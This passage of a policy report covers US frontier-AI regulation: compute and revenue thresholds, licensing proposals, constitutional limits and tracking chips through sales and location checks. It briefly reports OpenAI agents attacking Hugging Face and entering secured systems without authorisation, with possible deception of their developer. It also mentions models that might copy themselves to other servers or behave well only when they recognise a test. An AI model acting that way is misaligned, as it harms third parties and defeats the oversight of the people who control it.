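The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendment, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy California's two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue alone doesn't bring a company under these laws, so a bank that only buys access to a model has no duties under them.

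| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large frontier developers | No | Yes | Yes, renewed every year |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
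| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Summaries of the New York penalty differ. The table follows The Paypers, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a cap of $1 million for every violation. In all three states, a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

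Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and justify any important change within 30 days. The framework must cover danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

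The company still writes the framework, so a weak one can satisfy the law if it covers every required topic and the company follows it.

California also has few ways to find out whether a company keeps its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group is advocating for a stronger federal law, but the Illinois legislature evidently saw a similar gap. Auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents. They cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make their pay depend on the result. They will check whether the company has substantially complied with the law, not whether its framework is any good.

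All three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody as far as is known. It would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

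*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, examines how California should put its law into practice. Its title comes from a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. According to the study, California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. The state also needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

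The Carnegie study supports the law as a first step but says more should follow. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, so both now have a stake in the system they describe. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

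### A small developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion but earned $40 million last year. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it without checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under SB 53 this company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It does not have to write a safety framework or assess catastrophic risk. The $1 million penalty for failing to report an incident would not apply to it, because that penalty covers only large frontier developers (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial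 Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The Illinois penalty for the same failure also covers only large frontier developers.

The start-up would not even have had to publish its web address if better methods had let it build an equally dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build, because investors often pay for training years before customers do. The California definition also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales surge in February doesn't count as large until the following January. Counting affiliates' revenue does prevent a rich company from escaping the rules by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales. A spending trigger like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover the start-up with $2 billion, but not a cheap project.

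In their bill's findings, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that these companies' models might pose "significant catastrophic risk" in the future and need further legislation. Sparing smaller companies for now is reasonable if they stay well behind the frontier, but they may not.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that when the law passed, few models were above its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and DeepSeek's were below it. This gap matters because binding rules might make the most difference for developers like DeepSeek, which received a failing safety grade.

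### How a compute threshold erodes

Imagine that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took exactly 10^26 FLOP to train. Researchers keep finding better designs, data and training methods, so later developers can reach the same ability with less. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years a developer needs

C = 10^26 / r^t

If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that now requires 10^26 FLOP, the level of the threshold, will require about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, or one twenty-seventh as much. If the requirement falls sixfold each year, it will be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is lower, so it covers the ability for longer, but not by much. The requirement falls below that threshold after about two years at the threefold rate and about 15 months at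 the sixfold rate.

Published estimates of r vary a lot. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Their 95% interval is about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the threefold case is near the middle and the sixfold case is slightly above the upper end. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in early 2025.

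The estimates differ partly because some measure progress in recognising images and others in predicting text. Predicting text well is only an indirect measure of useful or dangerous abilities, and studies of text prediction leave out much of what developers gain by training a finished model further.

Efficiency gains from better algorithms also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that the gains they could trace in small-scale experiments and earlier studies came to less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the rest came from a design change that helps large models far more than small ones. A developer with few chips may therefore benefit less than the average rate suggests, which would make a compute threshold erode more slowly for the smallest developers. But a company just below a threshold of 10^26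 operations is not small in this sense.

Better training weakens a threshold based on training compute, and so does the computing power that customers use to run a model, which the threshold leaves out. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more computing power for this. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long users let them run.

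Even training compute is not simple to count. Early thresholds were based on the assumption that about 99% of it went into the first stage, text prediction. By mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%. SB 53 includes later stages by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. But its definition doesn't mention the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or the compute used in a failed run that it has to restart. A company near the threshold has a reason to choose the lower count, and two states with identical wording could reach different results.

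Developers who modify existing models are even harder to cover. Under the California and New York definitions, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone who downloads a large model and removes its refusals needs only a tiny fraction of that compute and seems to fall outside both laws, though the definition of a frontier model does count the original training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also notes that companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This excludes thousands of harmless projects,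 but also anyone who removes safeguards using little compute.

### Setting the line low, and keeping it useful

The argument for a low threshold is that it would miss few dangerous developers. In the earlier example with ten developers, two holdouts created most of the risk, so overlooking two careless companies could be much worse than burdening twenty careful ones. The burden can also be small, since a first duty to tell a regulator about a training run and test the resulting model would take far less work than a full safety framework. If efficiency improves threefold a year, each tenfold cut in the threshold adds about two years before a model with a given ability can be trained below it.

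Ball and Ramakrishnan object that governments have few technical experts and would waste their time on models that aren't at the frontier. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold also covers more researchers and small firms, who can't spread the cost of compliance over billions in revenue. Lowering the threshold to keep up with progress would make this much worse. After three years of sixfold annual progress, it would be close to the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. It would cover many harmless models, and regulators could no longer learn much from compute about which ones were dangerous.

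The most common remedy is to update the threshold regularly, but whether to raise or lower it depends on the state's aim. A state that wants to watch only the newest abilities has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to cover everyone who can build a certain dangerous model has to lower it as methods improve. A state with both aims therefore needs more than one threshold.

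California has also made its definition of a large developer slow to update. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version dropped that power, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead advise the legislature every year on "whether and how to update" the definitions (quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025), but the legislature must pass another law to change them. The European Commission can amend its compute threshold without a new act of parliament.

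A law that requires developers to meet several triggers at once spares some harmless companies but also exempts some dangerous ones. SB 1047 eventually required both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that ignores compute but requires $100 million of spending in a year and $5 million on a single model. To catch careless developers, a law needs to treat high compute, high spending or a worrying test result as enough by itself. New York's original bill went some way towards this by covering certain smaller models that cost at least $5 million, but the final act adopted California's coverage.

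The European Union can also correct for a badly placed threshold. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its benchmark results and number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose that risk. This gives officials considerable discretion, which companies will lobby over and challenge in court. This approach still handles erosion of the threshold and modified models better than any fixed number, provided that officials learn about the model in time. They may not, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to tell them that its model is dangerous.

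## Licensing the training and release of dangerous models

Once a legislature has decided which developers to cover, it can require them to get a licence before they train or release a model. In most kinds of business, a company may operate without permission until an authority shows that it has broken a rule or harmed somebody. Under licensing, the developer has to show beforehand that its plan is acceptably safe, and if there is too little evidence to tell, it has to wait.

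*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how American drug law came to work this way. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a new liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse, and if it did nothing, the drug could go on sale. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. A licensing law for AI would also have to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't respond in time, because automatic approval would put the burden back on an overworked regulator.

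### One application, step by step

Salvador then proposes a procedure for AI, taking most of the steps from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. As an example, the procedure could apply to the start-up from the previous section, which has $2 billion from investors and wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The start-up first registers by reporting how much compute it plans to use. Salvador sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so developers of smaller models would normally have nothing more to do. The start-up is above the threshold and must apply for permission to train. Its application has five parts:

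- the model's design, training data and intended customers
- a timetable for training
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at several points along the way
- safety measures during training and testing
- the security of every site that will hold the weights

The regulator uses the predictions to decide how strict the precautions must be. Developers have a reason to predict accurately, because they pay for safeguards they don't need if they predict too much and may have to pause in the middle of an expensive training run if they predict too little.

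A careless start-up would fail at this point. Suppose it hasn't predicted what its model could do in biology, because it only wants to sell a coding assistant, and has rented the cheapest computing power it could find without asking who else can reach the servers. The regulator can't tell how dangerous the model might become or how easily a thief could copy it, so it refuses permission to train. Training hasn't started and nobody has been harmed, and the start-up can apply again once it has made those predictions and found out who can reach the servers.

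Now suppose the start-up moves to a more secure data centre and predicts that halfway through training the model will answer 30 to 40% of the questions on a test of practical virology. At that point, the model answers 55%. The start-up has to revise its later predictions and tighten security to match. The regulator can order a pause if it would not have approved the run on the new predictions.

While the model trains, the start-up and the regulator also agree on what the start-up must show before release and which tests to use. Aviation rules make such requirements very specific. For example, a two-engine plane must be able to climb after take-off at a gradient of at least 1.2% from a height of 400 feet, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Early requirements for AI would be vaguer, so the start-up also has to write a safety case, a structured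 argument, with evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the product won't give substantial help to anyone trying to make a pathogen. Three smaller claims could support this: the model refuses such requests, a filter catches most of the answers the model should have refused to give, and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. Each smaller claim needs its own test results, so an examiner can see which one is weak.

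The regulator checks the results by getting full access to the model and repeating a sample of the tests, preferably without saying in advance which ones. It can also add private tests. Volkswagen showed why this matters when it fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Suppose the outside testers find that business customers could remove the model's refusals through a retraining service that the start-up plans to offer. The start-up can change the model and repeat much of the testing, or change the release. It drops the retraining service, and the regulator approves the release.

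The approval covers only the release that the start-up described. It might allow the company to sell access through its own servers, on the condition that it uses the filter and the account checks and does not publish the weights. The last condition matters most, because withdrawing the approval would achieve nothing once the weights were public.

After release, the start-up reports incidents, admits inspectors and repeats the tests periodically, since new tools can make an old model more capable. The regulator can fine the start-up, or suspend or revoke the approval. Salvador sees no need for regular renewal because models go out of date so quickly. Renewal would make more sense for a licence held by the company itself, whose security might worsen while it keeps training new models.

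### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made one of the earlier proposals for licensing. They would reserve it for work that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules couldn't control, and they thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They distinguish a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence is closer to what most industries have, but it comes too late if someone steals the weights first, or if the developer uses the model heavily inside the company without selling it. The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument that a deployment licence can come too late, since OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out.

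*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) also describes a possible licence for the hardware used to train models. Microsoft might need one for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would then need one licence to train a model there and another to release it.

Other dangerous industries have had approval in stages for decades:

| Industry | Permission before building or testing | Main evidence | Permission before sale or use | Afterwards |
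|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | FDA reviews plans for trials in people, in up to 30 days | Laboratory studies, then trials with thousands of patients | FDA approval, after a review of 6 to 10 months | Safety reviews, recalls |
| Aircraft | Special certificate to fly an experimental plane | Ground and flight tests against detailed rules | Certificate for the design, and another for production | Inspections, grounding of unsafe planes |
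| Nuclear reactors | Construction permit | Analysis of the design and its protections against accidents | Operating licence | Inspections, orders to shut down |
| Frontier AI (Salvador's proposal) | Permission to train | Tests during and after training, safety case | Approval of a stated kind of release | Repeat tests, inspections, withdrawal |

Reactors are the closest match to AI models in one respect, because both can harm strangers before their makers have sold anything, whereas a drug trial mainly endangers its volunteers. That is a good reason to require permission before training a model as well as before releasing it.

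The aviation record supports licensing, but it is a limited guide to AI. Salvador reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. This figure excludes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX abroad, which killed 346 people, and predates the collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67. The FAA also wrote its rules over decades in which investigators could study one crash after another. An AI regulator would start with very few accidents to study, and some of the accidents it is meant to prevent are too large for it to rely on learning from them afterward.

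### Proposals in Congress

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline under which developers of advanced models would need a licence from a new oversight body. To keep it, they would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit any company that applied. The senators' 2025 bill would not require a licence. Before deploying an advanced system, developers would instead have to take part in a new federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026 the senators were still asking for a vote on the bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and they wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

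The most severe proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented on 23 September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), a company would need a federal charter to develop advanced AI, and regulators could examine its systems, enter its premises and talk to its staff. Each advanced model would also need federal approval before public release. The bill would stop development of the most powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written its rules. A company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology for destruction.

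A permanent ban on superintelligence goes beyond licensing, because developers could not get permission whatever evidence of safety they offered. The definition of superintelligence therefore matters a great deal. Scripps News describes it under the bill as AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or that could plan humanity's destruction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists other criteria, including the ability to get into secured computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did that in July, so the ban would cover existing models if this ability alone were enough to meet the definition.

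Senator Mark Warner took a narrower approach with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would give the government 45 days of access to a model, compared with up to 30 under the White House's voluntary scheme. A right of access is weaker than a licence because the developer doesn't have to prove anything. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

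Other senators had been negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

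None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That makes hearings and House votes much more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has said he won't "stifle" AI's growth, can veto a bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat's vote, a licensing bill would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Unfinished bills also lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

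Compulsory audits look closer to becoming law than licences do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues say the new version would expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build other AI systems. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, but developers wouldn't need permission in ordinary cases.

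### Licensing the auditors instead

A government can also license the people who check developers. California legislators introduced two bills of this kind in 2025. Under SB 813, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence. Neither bill became law in 2025. That legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to reintroduce either bill if it had not passed by then.

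Private auditors can pay AI specialists industry salaries, and they can change a test without waiting for an agency to amend its regulations. But the two California bills would do little about a careless developer. Certification under SB 813 is voluntary, and its protection from lawsuits is worth least to a company that couldn't pay the damages anyway. AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one.

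Making audits compulsory solves this problem, but an auditor who depends on developers for business still has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois rule on auditors' pay deals with only part of this. At the federal level, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would require the largest developers to have outside audits twice a year, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A licensing regime could use the same auditors for most of the testing, while a public official with no customers to lose would decide whether to approve the model.

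### Whether regulators know enough

Most people who understand frontier models work at universities or for the companies that a regulator would have to judge. Smith considers the government's lack of expertise one of the main difficulties and looks at where it might find that expertise. The Commerce Department already runs a testing body and administers export controls on chips. The Energy Department has national laboratories, supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. A new agency could concentrate on AI but would have to hire its entire staff.

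A licence reduces the problem because the applicant has to produce and explain the evidence. Finding flaws in the applicant's argument takes fewer people than building the model, though they need to be just as skilled. Some officials also have practice, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024. Lau and Frame (2026) report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements this year.

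A regulator that depends on the industry for knowledge may come to share the industry's views. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials between roles and making them wait before joining a company they used to regulate. Even an experienced agency can fail, however. In 2014, when the FAA was more than half a century old, Boeing persuaded it to exempt the 737 MAX from one of its requirements, and according to Salvador, Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the plane.

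### Incumbents and delay

Licensing often benefits established companies, because they can afford lawyers and already know the officials. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. Salvador thinks the burden on small firms is a fairly easy problem to solve.

Waiting for a license can cost a developer more than the paperwork. Suppose a start-up owns $1 billion worth of chips that lose all their value over four years. Each month of waiting costs it about $21 million. A large company can use its chips for another product in the meantime. Subsidies for legal fees wouldn't remove this disadvantage. A fixed date for the decision and permission to run smaller experiments until then would help more.

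Delay is also a problem for the whole industry. The FDA takes 6 to 10 months to review a new drug, after trials that can last years. In 2024 Salvador assumed that developers would release a new generation of models every one or two years, but Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April 2026 and Mythos 5 was public by June. At this pace, a regulator could not fully review every release. The proposed procedure saves time by having the tests planned while the model trains, and the regulator could give small changes to an approved model a much shorter review.

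Some of the delay that licensing causes is deliberate. If every developer has to wait for approval, none of them gains much by skipping its tests, so there is less pressure to race. But licensing doesn't restrain foreign rivals, and Salvador counts the possible loss of the American lead among the serious unsolved problems. A badly designed licence could also slow safety research, because researchers need capable models to study.

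### Whether the US Constitution allows it

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government measures that block speech before it occurs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that requiring a licence to release a model could count as a prior restraint if courts treat AI as speech. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this.

Their answer differs for each part of a model. Training algorithms are probably speech, since engineers write and discuss them. The weights probably aren't, because they instruct a machine and nobody reads them. The text that people produce with a model is probably their own speech. The closest precedent is Daniel Bernstein's 1990s challenge to a rule that required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. He won, but the judges did not extend the protection to code that only a machine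 reads. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

If a court decided that a licence restricts speech, it would next ask whether the restriction depends on the speech's content. A restriction based on content must serve a compelling purpose and go little further than that purpose requires, while other restrictions need only an important public purpose, which courts have accepted highway safety to be. Testing whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon involves judging content, so a licence that required it might face the stricter standard. Mark and Scher think it could still meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, although the government had not shown that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher are less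 confident about restrictions meant to prevent loss of control, a risk that some judges may find too abstract.

Courts also expect a system that licenses speech to have procedural safeguards, unless its rules are neutral about content. The standards must be clear, decisions must be prompt, and the applicant must be able to go to a judge. The government must also justify a refusal, which conflicts with putting the burden of proof on the developer. In practice, the regulator would need to name the test that the applicant had failed or never run, and couldn't refuse a license simply because it had doubts.

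Such safeguards help developers even where the Constitution doesn't require them. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted them at the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know the legal basis for the controls. Under a licensing law, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to show.

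Mark and Scher expect government slowness to be a bigger obstacle than free speech. Courts want Congress to give an agency clear authority before it takes on a question this large. Even with that authority, an agency may take longer to write a rule than developers take to make it obsolete.

### Testing cannot prove that a model is safe

Nobody can measure whether a model would, given the chance, copy itself to another server as reliably as an inspector can measure how steeply a plane climbs. The model might behave well because it recognises the test. As Smith points out, developers still discover new abilities after release. Salvador thinks approval could fail unless researchers work out how to write a complete list of requirements and how to show that a model meets them.

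If nobody can show that a powerful model is safe, licensing has a serious weakness, but every argument for releasing the model without a licence is also weakened, because the developer doesn't know whether it is safe either. A regulator can still judge whether a particular release is acceptable under certain conditions, such as a small number of known customers and a reliable way to switch the model off.

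The disagreement is about how to decide when the evidence cannot establish whether a model is safe. A regulator that required proof of safety would approve nothing, so licensing would amount to a ban, while one that accepted a pass on today's tests would sometimes approve a model that later turned out to be dangerous. Legislators should therefore state how much risk they are willing to accept, because otherwise officials will decide that themselves for each application.

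### The developer who never applies

A licensing process screens only the developers who apply, and someone who wants to build a weapon won't. By itself, the process could burden honest developers without affecting malicious ones. But a licensing law also makes it illegal to train or release a dangerous model without a license, so it covers developers who never apply.

A licensing law would make unlicensed work an offence in itself. At present, an American company can lawfully train a model of any size and accept almost any risk, though a few states impose transparency duties. Police who discovered a suspicious training run would usually need evidence that somebody was planning a crime before they could act. Under a licensing law, they would need to show only that the run was large enough to require a licence and didn't have one. The United States already treats certain dangerous germs and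 toxins this way. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess them must register with the government, undergo security checks and admit inspectors, and an unregistered person who keeps anthrax at home breaks the law regardless of intent.

A licence also gives suppliers something simple to check. A cloud company can't tell what a customer intends, but it can ask for a licence number and refuse to sell large amounts of computing power to anyone without one. If its competitors have to do the same, it loses no business by refusing. Salvador adds that such checks could stop a developer from splitting one training run between two cloud orders to stay below the threshold. Some researchers have proposed building a check into the chips.

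Licensing also helps investigators, because honest developers identify themselves. If 50 large training runs take place in a year and 47 have licences, investigators only need to look into the other three.

The conditions on licensed developers may hinder criminals more than the offence does. A malicious developer is likely to start from someone else's weights, and a licence can require the companies that train the most dangerous models to guard their weights properly and keep them off the internet.

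Licensing does much less about models that are already public. A person who retrains a downloaded model on a few chips uses too little compute to need a licence, and no supplier would notice such a small chip order. Licensed companies can also cheat, for example by using an unapproved model for their own research. Salvador considers this kind of cheating harder to prevent than secret training.

Secret training of a frontier model seems easier to detect because few data centres are large enough for it. But Salvador is confident of this partly because a 2023 executive order required owners of the largest computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so officials enforcing a licensing law today would first have to find out where those clusters are.

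## Finding developers who do not come forward

A developer who trains a dangerous model without permission won't register or file reports, so somebody else has to notice. That could be the company that sold the chips, the company that rents them out, the electricity supplier or an employee. Most proposals for finding such developers track computing power from the chip factory to the data centre, because it is harder to hide than anything else a frontier model requires.

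### Why investigators would follow the chips

Training data and algorithms are information, so a developer can copy them without anyone noticing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to control. It is detectable, since a large training run fills a building with equipment and uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since a seller can refuse to supply chips. It is quantifiable, so a rule can set the number of operations above which a duty applies.

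Few companies make the chips, too. As of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel did the most advanced manufacturing, and Taiwan's TSMC dominated it. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world made processors below 14 nanometres, a class that includes AI chips.

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI hardware by readiness. A "currently deployable" mechanism has at least a working prototype, and a "near-term" one could be built by engineers without new research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Eight of the 20 are currently deployable in at least one version, and most of these are ordinary records, inspections and legal restrictions. The table covers the mechanisms that could reveal a hidden developer and adds whistleblowers, whom Ansari's study omits.

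| Check | Who tells whom | Readiness | Required in the US or EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Exporters tell the US Commerce Department when they apply for a licence | Deployable now | For restricted exports, not for sales inside the US |
| Chip registry | Each owner tells a registry about sales, moves and scrapped chips | Near-term | No |
| Location checks | Chips reply to trusted servers, whose operator informs officials | Near-term | Not yet, but a US bill would require tracking |
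| Know-your-customer rules | Cloud companies identify customers and report suspicious ones | Near-term | Only for some customers of data centres abroad |
| Reports of large training runs | Developers tell a regulator | Deployable now | In the EU; no US federal duty |
| Electricity and heat | Data centres or utilities report power use; satellites photograph sites | Deployable now, for rough detection | In the EU, for energy policy |
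| Meters and licences inside chips | Chips count their own operations and need permission to keep running | Requires R&D | No |
| Whistleblowers | Employees tell a prosecutor or regulator | Not rated | No duty to report, but some legal protection |

### From the factory to the buyer

A company that designs its own AI chip usually pays a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, to produce it, so the foundry is the first business that could notice a suspicious customer. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced extra checks for foundries and for the firms that package finished chips (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). These firms must presume that a sufficiently advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the government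 has approved its designer or they can show otherwise. The bureau made that presumption harder to overcome in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Most developers buy finished chips instead, so the seller knows who they are. An exporter that needs a licence has to name the buyer to the government. When one American company sells chips to another, it needs no licence, and the record of the sale normally stays with the seller.

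Sales records also don't show where a chip goes after the first buyer resells it. A chip registry would track this by giving every advanced chip an identity number and requiring its owners to report what happens to it, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Until a registry exists, customs statistics give a rougher picture of where chips go. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Smuggling probably explains part of this, but many of the chips may have been imported openly, because Chinese companies could apparently rent chips there that they couldn't buy.

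A location check tests whether a chip is still near its declared address. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so if the round trip over fibre takes no longer than that, the chip can't be more than 100 km from the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but making it seem closer would require something much harder, such as stealing the key. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

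Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. The software uses server data and signal delays and already covers more than 100,000 chips, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one warehouse in Singapore from another. Nvidia will also inspect equipment after delivery, though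 TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalty for customers who don't comply.

Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is. The chip can stay at its declared address while somebody on another continent uses it over the internet.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

A cloud company already records, for billing, how many chips each customer rents, for how long, how they are connected and how much power they draw. It may know much less about who the customer really is. A know-your-customer rule, like those banks have long had to follow, would require the company to find out who owns and runs the customer and what the computing power is for. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud companies also count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions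 of a legal threshold. The company could do this without looking at the customer's code or data.

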